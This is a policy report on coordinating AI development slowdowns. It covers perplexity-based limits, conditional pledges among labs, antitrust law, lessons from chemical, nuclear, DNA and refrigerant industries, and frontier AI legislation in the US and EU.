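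Perplexity has an advantage over training compute as a basis for limits. A fixed cap on compute becomes weaker as training methods improve, but a perplexity limit would reflect at least some of those improvements. Companies also track prediction error throughout training, so they could see a limit approaching and stop.

But perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it covers only pretraining. OpenAI's own scores show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models came out almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from reinforcement learning and from letting models reason at length before answering. If companies had agreed in 2023 on a limit just below GPT-4's score, it would have stopped very little of that progress.

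The scores are also hard to compare between companies because each divides text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes its perplexity look lower. Suppose two companies' models predict the same passage equally well, with a total error of 800. If one company divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, the first model scores 0.80 per token, while the second scores 0.64 and appears to have crossed a limit of 0.68. Dividing the total error by the number of characters instead would remove this difference.

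The companies would also need a common test text that none of them had used in training. An outside auditor could keep a secret collection of text and test every model on it, since OpenAI could hardly give its internal code to rivals. The other measurements Pachocki mentions would have to cover reasoning and dangerous skills such as hacking.

A harder problem is that Altman and Brockman want limits relative to human ability, and a perplexity score, such as 0.70, does not correspond to any particular degree of superiority over people. According to The Vanguard USA, Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity does not map directly onto tasks and that nobody knows the lowest achievable score. Developers would have to choose the first ceiling mainly by judging which abilities might appear beyond it, and Pachocki does not claim to know what those will be.

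He argues that time is short because AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as early as 2027. But he does not specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), which cites Reuters. Altman has suggested discussing perplexity in the standards talks that companies agreed to under the White House Accord.

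### Promising to slow down if rivals do

A company that adopted such a ceiling alone would risk losing customers and its lead. A conditional pledge removes this risk.

In Gan's figures for three racing companies, a company's payoff is 1 in an all-out race, about 0.8 if it holds back alone and 3.3 if all three hold back. Suppose each company promises to hold back only if the other two make the same promise. A company that signs then gets 3.3 if both others sign and 1 if either refuses, so it never ends up holding back alone for 0.8. Refusing to sign gains it nothing, because its refusal releases the others from their promises.

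However, a conditional pledge does not make companies want to keep it. Once all three have slowed down, a company that secretly speeds up gets about 5.7, so the others would have to notice the breach quickly.

Several company leaders have said they might slow down alongside others:

- In June 2026, Anthropic made a slowdown pledge that applied only if every rival did the same, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary.
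- Altman told OpenAI's staff in September that the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading developers, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026).
- Hassabis has publicly supported having the ability to slow down, a Google researcher wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier*.

Only Anthropic's statement comes close to a full conditional pledge. Being open to a slowdown, or wanting the ability to slow down, does not commit a company to act if its rivals agree.

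A pledge also has to specify which rivals must join. Tech Trenches calls Anthropic's June promise "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will." That prediction is probably right if "every rival" includes Chinese companies and any newcomer. A company could instead name its two or three closest rivals. That condition would be easier to meet, but any company left out could keep going at full speed while the others slowed down. A pledge among American companies would probably have to expire before a Chinese company could overtake them.

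OpenAI's 2018 charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. The charter suggests that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. But OpenAI itself decides whether a rival shares its values and how likely that rival is to succeed, so it could easily conclude that the condition has not been met. A useful trigger would be an event that outsiders can observe, such as three named companies signing the same text or an auditor reporting a test result.

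Even a simple delay is hard to verify. Outsiders never saw Anthropic's original November date for training its next model, and they may not see when training begins, as Tech Trenches points out. Anthropic mentioned a delay of more than a month in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real, but investors have only Anthropic's account of the dates.

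OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, NDTV Profit reported. Evaluators embedded in the companies could tell each one whether the others had slowed down, but only if the evaluators could see large training runs and how much capability research the companies' AI models were doing. Irving doubts conditional pledges on the grounds that companies seldom act on ambiguous evidence about rivals. Clearer evidence from evaluators would weaken that objection.

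### When cooperation breaks the law

Conditional pledges may also create a legal problem, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal whatever their purpose, including those that fix prices, limit output or divide markets. They judge most others by whether the harm to competition outweighs the benefits. The government can bring criminal charges for the most serious violations, and injured customers and rivals can sue for three times their losses.

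*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists output restrictions, price fixing, market allocation and the exchange of sensitive information as the main legal concerns about cooperation between AI developers. A joint pause could count as an output restriction, since customers would get fewer new models or get them later. Agreements to limit research can also break the law. In 1969, the US government sued the leading American carmakers for allegedly agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls, and the companies settled.

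A joint pause may violate antitrust law even if the companies have good motives. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected any defense "based on the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable." AI companies would be making a similar argument if they said they needed to pause because competition was making them careless.

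AI companies would have a better chance of defending a narrower agreement, such as one that set a common safety test and restricted only models that failed it. A court could see this as a safety standard, and courts often accept standards that an industry sets by a fair and impartial process. The carmakers' case also differs because the government accused them of delaying a safety improvement, whereas an AI pause is meant to give safety research time to catch up. But a pause would still be an agreement among rivals to limit what they develop.

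A company can create legal risk by publicly offering to do something if its rivals do the same, even before any of them accepts. In 2006, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper advertising inserts, of using an earnings call to invite its only rival to stop a price war. Valassis had described what it would do if its rival cooperated, and it settled the case. An AI company that publicly offers to slow down if named competitors do so makes a similar offer, although about safety rather than prices. A conditional pledge, which best protects a company from competitive losses, could therefore be legally riskier than an unconditional one.

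Companies can still do a good deal together:

- They can lobby jointly for a law that slows all of them, because American law generally protects requests to the government even when competitors make them together.
- Each can decide to slow down alone, even if it hopes others will follow, provided they have no agreement.
- They can usually share safety methods and reports of accidents with little risk if they leave out prices, release dates and other commercial plans.

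Felstead argues that fear of a lawsuit may discourage useful cooperation even when that fear is unfounded. He notes that in 2024 Anthropic asked regulators which kinds of safety coordination were allowed. But antitrust law does not prevent OpenAI from setting and publishing its own first perplexity limit. If OpenAI waits for rivals, it does so mainly because of competition, although the law may make it harder for them to join.

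### Four ways to coordinate a pause

*Coordinated Pausing*, published in 2023 by the AI governance researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, sets out a way to link a pause to evidence of danger. It works as follows:

1. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the result and pause related work.
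4. Researchers study the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
5. The developers resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

Unlike the pause in the 2023 letter, this one is triggered by a test result and covers only related work. If a test showed that a model could design biological weapons, for example, developers might pause work on biology while continuing other research. A narrower pause means each company loses less by joining. But companies would have to agree on what counts as related, which is difficult when a general improvement in reasoning strengthens every ability.

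Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ in who can make a company pause.

| Version | Why a company would pause | Main weakness | Risk under competition law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself | Its own judgment and public pressure | Rivals may carry on | Low, if there is no secret agreement |
| Developers sign an agreement | The agreement and fear that others will stop cooperating | Companies may hide a failed test | High |
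| Developers share an auditor | They agree to pause if any model fails the auditor's tests | The auditor needs full access and independence | Medium |
| A law requires it | Government penalties | Legislation is slow and may not cover foreign developers | Low |

The pauses of August and September 2026 resembled a slowdown in which each developer decides for itself, because nobody could require the others to follow.

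A signed agreement gives each company more assurance that the others will comply, but only if someone can enforce it. If the agreement breaks antitrust law, American courts will not enforce it, and anyone suing the companies could use evidence of the deal against them. The companies would then have to rely on the threat that everyone would resume racing if one of them broke the agreement.

A shared auditor would help with both secrecy and measurement. It could apply the same tests to every model and announce a failure without telling rivals how the model worked. The companies would then be less likely to exchange commercial secrets, but their promise to obey the auditor would still be an agreement among competitors. They would have a stronger legal case if independent experts wrote the tests and the companies could not use the tests to exclude a rival. Under the White House Accord, however,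 each company hires its own auditor, and the companies have not promised to pause when another company's model fails.

If a law required the pause, companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with each other. A law can also bind developers that would never sign a voluntary agreement, at least within a country's jurisdiction. A much broader bill in the United States, from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, would ban superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

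### How a joint slowdown could become lawful

Felstead wants the US government to protect safety cooperation through legislation or official guidance, and suggests building on existing frameworks for joint research and information sharing. For example, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research projects that companies report to the government. Courts have to weigh the benefits of such a project, and anyone who sues can recover only their actual losses instead of three times that amount. This could help companies that develop safety tests together. But the act generally does not cover agreements that restrict the companies' separate research, so it would probably not protect an agreement to pause.

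Companies can also describe a plan to the US Justice Department and ask whether it would object. A favorable answer would reassure them but would not prevent private lawsuits or bind a court. The Justice Department and the FTC also had general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, but withdrew them in December 2024.

The president's signature does not by itself solve the Accord's antitrust problem. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that approval by government officials does not make an illegal agreement lawful unless Congress has authorized it. Crowell & Moring has raised antitrust concerns about the Accord's standards meetings. Those concerns would grow if the companies used the meetings to agree on Altman's perplexity limits, because they would then be discussing how far each could develop its products.

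Congress could remove most of the legal risk by passing an act that permits agreements on speed under government supervision. A carefully written exemption would cover only limits based on a published safety finding, require an outside auditor, exclude agreements on prices or customers, and expire after a set time. Without these conditions, leading companies could use safety as a reason to slow competitors that were catching up. Altman and Brockman argue in their post that competition drives progress and prevents a concentration of power.

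European law raises a similar problem. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits companies from making agreements that restrict competition, and it lists limits on technical development as an example. It can apply to American companies if their agreement affects the European market. An agreement may qualify for an exemption if it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts companies no more than necessary and leaves enough competition. AI companies could argue that safer models meet the first two conditions. But if every leading developer joined, they might struggle to show that enough competition remained.

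The European Commission has punished companies for agreeing to limit how far they would develop a technology. In 2021, it fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the agreement. AI companies could argue more easily for an exemption, because they would be holding back a technology they consider dangerous, while the carmakers held back one that reduced harm. But the AI companies would still have to prove that they met all four conditions.

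## When have other industries kept shared promises?

BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen kept their agreement on emissions technology for about five years, so rivals can evidently keep a promise that saves all of them money. A promise to spend more on safety or give up a profitable product is harder to keep, because each company gains by leaving the expense to the others. Chemical companies, nuclear utilities, DNA suppliers and refrigerant makers have all faced this problem, with very different results.

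### Chemical companies without penalties

In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Five years later, the main American trade association launched Responsible Care, a program that every member had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and graded its own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." The association had not expelled any member for falling short when King and Lenox examined the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

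King and Lenox compared members with nonmembers, using the toxic chemical emissions that plants must report to the US government. Their data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business.

Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join the program. Members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than nonmembers, but this difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies. The safer conclusion is that membership did not speed up improvement. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so anyone who looked only at members could have credited the program with progress that nonmembers were making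 too.

King and Lenox suggest that the program worked as a "smoke screen." Outsiders could not easily tell a careful member from a careless one, so a heavy polluter could join, gain respectability and change little. King and Lenox acknowledge that members may also have looked dirtier at the start because they reported their emissions more accurately.

The program seems to have done more to prevent accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covers 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001. Companies chose whether to join, so members may already have differed from nonmembers. To isolate the program's effect, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used variation in regulatory pressure over pollution, which influenced whether a company joined but, they argue, not how many accidents its plants had. They estimated that membership prevented about three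 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69% reduction. Matching members' plants with similar nonmembers' plants gave a much smaller estimate, about 0.7 accidents per 100 plants.

Responsible Care might reduce accidents but not pollution because an explosion is costly to the company that has it and embarrassing to its competitors, while neighbors bear much of the harm from routine emissions. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, measured the damage to competitors by tracking their share prices for five days after chemical accidents. Before Bhopal, an average accident reduced the share prices of other companies in the same line of business by about 0.3%. The loss was about 1.1% between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, and negligible after the program began.

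Nonmembers benefited from this recovery as much as members did, so a company could enjoy the industry's better reputation without joining. The recovery may also have weakened the program, because once investors stopped punishing the whole industry for one company's accident, other companies had less reason to press that company to be careful.

Responsible Care began requiring outside certification in 2005, which should have helped if the main problem was that companies graded themselves. Two later studies compared members with nonmembers from 1996 to 2010. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) covered 821 plants and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 plants and found no significant effect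 on accidents.

One possible reason is that the codes prescribed procedures, not results, so a company could pass an audit without polluting less. The audits under the White House Accord have a similar weakness.

### Nuclear utilities that inspect each other

American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the accident at the Three Mile Island power plant in 1979. Its founding chairman called each plant's owner "a hostage of each other licensee," since an accident anywhere could turn the public against every reactor. Barnett and King note that the share prices of electric utilities fell after Three Mile Island. INPO differs from Responsible Care mainly in what happens to a member that performs badly:

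1. INPO inspects the plant, with experienced staff from other utilities on the team.
2. It gives the plant a numerical grade and discusses the findings with the company's chief executive, but does not publish them.
3. If the company does not fix the problems, INPO can take them to its board and press for new leadership or a shutdown.
4. A poor grade can raise the plant's insurance premiums.
5. INPO can also take its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, which can impose fines or revoke the plant's license.

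James Ellis, a former head of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), lists chief executives' involvement, numerical grades and insurance rates among the reasons INPO works. Insurance is closely tied to INPO because utilities buy policies from a company they own together, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), the company insures only INPO members.

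*Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, notes that INPO has no legal authority over utilities. But INPO has occasionally relied on the authority of the regulator, the NRC. King and Lenox report that INPO twice showed its assessments to the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Trout describes how INPO got a plant owner's two top executives fired by leaking damaging information to the regulator.

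This system took years to build. According to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, some members challenged INPO in its first five years. Senior executives then reviewed the organization and gave it more authority.

The best-known study of INPO is *Hostages of Each Other* by the political scientist Joseph Rees, who followed its development in detail and judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. He could not compare members with nonmembers, because every utility with a nuclear plant had joined. Reactors ran about 60% of the time a year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% by 2010, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). But the government also tightened its rules after the accident and operators gained experience, so INPO's share of the improvement is uncertain.

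INPO also worked under easier conditions than Responsible Care. It had far fewer members (27, according to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*), and King and Lenox note that regulation reduced competition among them. Safe operation also helped to pay for itself. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), an INPO executive says that even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million.

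INPO may lose its complete coverage as new companies enter the industry. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a government program for advanced reactors belonged to INPO's program for reactor suppliers. Most of the new developers have never built a reactor, and some see INPO as more red tape. An adviser to one of them said it was too early to commit to a system designed around much larger reactors.

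Meanwhile, the NRC is reducing its own oversight. Its chair described INPO's inspections as "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" and has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify fewer government inspections. But INPO's influence depends partly on a regulator that can act when persuasion fails, so INPO could become less effective if the NRC withdraws.

### DNA suppliers and desktop machines

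Biologists can order custom DNA by sending a genetic sequence to a supplier, which makes the molecule. In 2009, five leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium to keep dangerous sequences away from people who might misuse them. Members compare each order with a database of pathogens and toxins and check who the customer is. Staff examine suspicious orders more closely, and a nonmember can save the time and money this takes.

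The consortium has estimated that its members have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. That is a large share for a voluntary scheme, but someone refused by a member can try the remaining suppliers. Laboratories can also buy desktop machines that make short strands of DNA, which a skilled user can join into longer ones. Unless the machine screens sequences, no supplier checks what the user makes.

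In a test published in 2024, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used simple methods to disguise orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which they placed with 38 suppliers. Thirty-six suppliers, including members of the consortium, shipped the fragments. The sales were legal, and the test does not show how many undisguised orders screening stops. But it shows that wide membership is of limited use if the agreed check is easy to evade.

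The suppliers can at least improve that check together. In 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that screening software often failed to recognize their genes. They worked with the software's developers on a fix before publishing. The updated software caught about 97% of the redesigned sequences most likely to work, but it makes no difference at companies that do not screen.

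The DNA industry offers the closest parallel to joint promises by AI companies. Desktop machines that make DNA resemble open-weight models, because both let customers do privately what a supplier could otherwise refuse to do for them. But the DNA industry has one advantage, since the owner of a desktop machine, unlike someone who has downloaded a model, must keep buying chemicals for it.

### Refrigerants and a binding treaty

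In 1974, chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. The following year, DuPont, the largest producer, promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. It then opposed new limits and, in the early 1980s, scaled back its search for substitutes.

Governments agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production by the end of the century. In early March 1988, DuPont rejected a request from three US senators to act on its old promise. About three weeks later, after a scientific panel reported ozone losses over the Northern Hemisphere, the company announced it would phase out CFCs.

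The new evidence clearly mattered, since it met the condition DuPont had set. But the treaty now limited DuPont's competitors too, and customers would need substitutes that DuPont was well placed to sell. For 13 years DuPont had not acted on its own judgment of the evidence, and it is hard to know whether it would have in 1988 without the treaty. Governments later tightened the limits, and rich countries ended almost all CFC production by 1996.

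The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with countries that had not joined. Members had to stop trading CFCs with nonmembers, and later stopped importing certain products containing CFCs from them, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out to attract producers would therefore lose much of its export market. Developing countries that joined received financial help and about ten more years to comply. The economist Scott Barrett argues that the trade restrictions made joining worthwhile once enough other countries had joined. By 2009, every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty.

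Outsiders could check compliance with the Montreal Protocol by measuring the air. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of the banned gas CFC-11 had risen by about 25% since 2012. A year later, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell sharply soon afterward. China had ratified the treaty long before, so membership had not prevented the violation, but monitoring stations in other countries helped expose it.

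### Two pauses in biology

Biologists have twice agreed to stop certain experiments. In July 1974, a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone two kinds of work with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Researchers appear to have complied. The pause ended after about seven months, when scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on safety precautions that allowed most of the work to resume. The main US funding agency turned these precautions into guidelines for its grant holders in 1976.

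In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers paused experiments that could make the H5N1 bird flu virus spread more easily between mammals. They planned to stop for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year while governments and health agencies reviewed the risks. They then resumed work in countries that had settled their safety rules. Researchers with US funding had to wait for new rules from the US government.

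Both pauses involved small groups of scientists who depended on public funding and wanted to publish their work. A scientist who secretly broke the agreement would have struggled to publish the result, whereas an AI company can profit from a secret advance without telling anyone how it was made.

### What made promises hold

In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King, one of the researchers who evaluated Responsible Care, says effective programs have outside pressure that can discipline members, impartial checks and a forum for changing the rules. The cases above suggest that success also depends on conditions in the industry itself, which a well-written agreement cannot create.

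| Condition | Evidence from other industries | Position of AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Few members | INPO has a few dozen members, while Responsible Care had about 160 | Good at the frontier, where only a few companies compete |
| Visible conduct | INPO inspects plants, and scientists can detect CFCs in the air | Mixed, because outsiders see released models but little internal research |
| A shared loss from one member's accident | Chemical accidents reduced competitors' share prices after Bhopal | Plausible, but nobody has measured it |
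| A credible sanction | INPO can affect insurance premiums and alert a regulator | Weak, since no joint commitment contains a penalty |
| A way to reach outsiders | Trade restrictions gave countries a reason to join the Montreal Protocol | Mostly missing, especially for developers of open models |

These conditions can partly make up for one another. The recombinant DNA pause had no formal penalties, but the group was small and its members' work was hard to hide. Outside checks were not enough for Responsible Care, perhaps because companies still chose their own targets. With so few cases, nobody can say how much each condition contributes.

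The shared loss is the hardest to judge for AI. Barnett and King cite earlier research on car recalls, which found that when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more value than the company making the recall. A serious accident at one AI company could likewise bring public anger or strict rules on all of them. A smaller failure might just send that company's customers to a rival, which would then have little reason to help prevent the next one.

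Trout expects a major AI accident to harm the whole industry, much as Three Mile Island harmed nuclear power. He thinks the Frontier Model Forum could be the beginning of an INPO for AI, but that it has "a very long way to go." Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has a commercial interest in giving insurers a large role. By his own account, private insurers already covered the utilities' liability before Three Mile Island, and this did not prevent the accident.

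### Where the comparison fails

INPO and Responsible Care both followed disasters. According to Jennifer Nash, who studied trade associations' environmental codes, associations have imposed them only in industries that the public distrusts or considers unsafe. The break-ins of 2026 gave AI companies a milder warning, and the White House Accord came less than three months after the attack on Hugging Face. But if the worst warnings about AI are right, companies cannot wait for a disaster like Bhopal, because people might not regain control afterward.

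INPO's inspectors also had a much clearer idea of good practice than AI inspectors would. They could watch operators at work and compare one plant with dozens of similar ones. AI researchers are still developing ways to tell whether a model is safe. An INPO for AI would have to help invent the standards it enforced, while its members kept changing the technology.

These cases differ most from a joint slowdown in AI in how much they slowed the work. Under Responsible Care, INPO and DNA screening, companies agreed to work more carefully but could produce as much as they liked. INPO even helped its members sell more electricity. The CFC phaseout and the two pauses in biology restricted the activity itself, so they are closer to an AI slowdown. But CFC producers could sell substitutes, and the biologists stopped only a few kinds of experiments for a year or less. AI companies that paused together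 could keep selling their existing models, but they would give up the main thing they compete on.

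## What would bind the large companies, and would it reach everyone else?

Unlike a promise, a law also binds companies that refused to sign on, and a government can fine those that break it. A pause required by law also avoids the antitrust risk of a pause that rivals arrange among themselves. By December 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had laws on frontier models, and a bill was pending in the US Congress. None of these measures sets a general limit on how fast companies may develop AI, and the main thresholds are too high to cover some strong open models.

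### State laws

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

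New York's RAISE Act uses the same thresholds and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and raises the maximum fine to $3 million for repeat violations. The legislature first passed a version that banned the release of any model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped the ban. Illinois' SB 315 requires outside safety audits, which the California and New York laws do not.

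Companies can dispute what their own frameworks require. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework called for. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. A loosely drafted framework makes such accusations easier to answer.

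A company can also keep its stricter promises out of the document it files. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. California can hold Anthropic to the framework, but the policy remains a single-company pledge.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Developers must provide technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

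The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the enforcement record is still short.

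A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Under its safety chapter, developers of the riskiest models commit to assessing dangers throughout development, bringing in outside evaluators in most cases and reporting to the Commission's AI Office. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and no Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

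Despite its refusal, Meta must still carry out the Act's duties and show in some other way that it has done so. By contrast, a company that declined to sign the Seoul commitments did not have to explain its decision to anyone.

Open models are exempt from some of the documentation rules, but not if they pose systemic risk. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than about a third of the original training compute. This threshold protects small companies that adapt an open model to their own needs, but it also exempts people who remove a model's safeguards, since that takes very little compute.

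### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which the House referred to two committees when Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026, as LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers of developer, each with all the duties of the tier below:

- A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It must publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents.
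- A large frontier developer also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. It must follow a published safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements, and have an outside auditor check each year that it has done so.
- A very large frontier developer had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must retain a federally licensed assessor to judge whether its safeguards are adequate.

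The assessor has a broader task than the auditor in the White House Accord, who checks only that a company's controls work as designed. But the bill defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer that expects enormous benefits could therefore pass even if its model poses a substantial risk.

An assessor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on new findings. A company that disobeyed could owe $10 million a day. This power could stop one dangerous model in an emergency, but it would not slow the company's rivals.

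The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also let companies weaken their frameworks, as long as the frameworks still met the federal minimum and the companies published a justification within 30 days of any significant change. OpenAI could have added its clause on careless rivals under these rules.

| Instrument | Main threshold | Who checks | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
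| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same as California | State attorney general and a new state office | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations for the strictest duties | European Commission | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
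| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 10²⁶ operations, with higher tiers by revenue and spending | Auditors, licensed assessors and the Commerce Department | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |

The July version of the bill would have stopped states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. On 19 November, she proposed letting stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that her rewrite would require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, and that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes.

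Technology companies prefer a single national standard. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association says conflicting state rules burden small businesses most. This argument is weaker against the frontier laws, which don't apply to small businesses unless they train very large models. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, said "three years is a lifetime in AI" in response to a proposed three-year ban on state rules.

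Fiefia's frontier AI bill died in Utah's senate this year after the White House called it "unfixable," according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The administration has also set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that the president cannot abolish state laws on his own, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

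The FRONTIER Act will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, but they will have neither the 60 Senate votes most bills need nor enough votes to override a veto. President Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). A federal law would therefore need some Republican support and probably Trump's signature.

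### Developers below the thresholds

DeepSeek built R1, its early rival to OpenAI's o1, on its V3 model. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate, training it took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one, so a model close to the frontier could have escaped the strictest rules in both places.

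Later open models may have used more compute, but better training methods keep lowering the amount needed for a given capability. The Commission can still designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them.

One alternative is to define the frontier by performance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any general-purpose model no more than a year behind the best. On most estimates, the leading Chinese open models trail by four to seven months, so they would be covered. The drawback is that a developer may not know how well a model performs until after training, whereas it can calculate the number of training operations in advance.

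The FRONTIER Act would cover open-weight models above the threshold. The bill counts releasing weights as a significant change that can require a new risk assessment. But the developer could publish its report on the same day as the weights, leaving no time for anyone to act on it before the release.

Foreign developers are harder to reach, even where the law covers them. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores, but people in Italy could still download the model weights. A fine or a ban has the most effect on a company that needs local customers, and a developer of free models may not need them.

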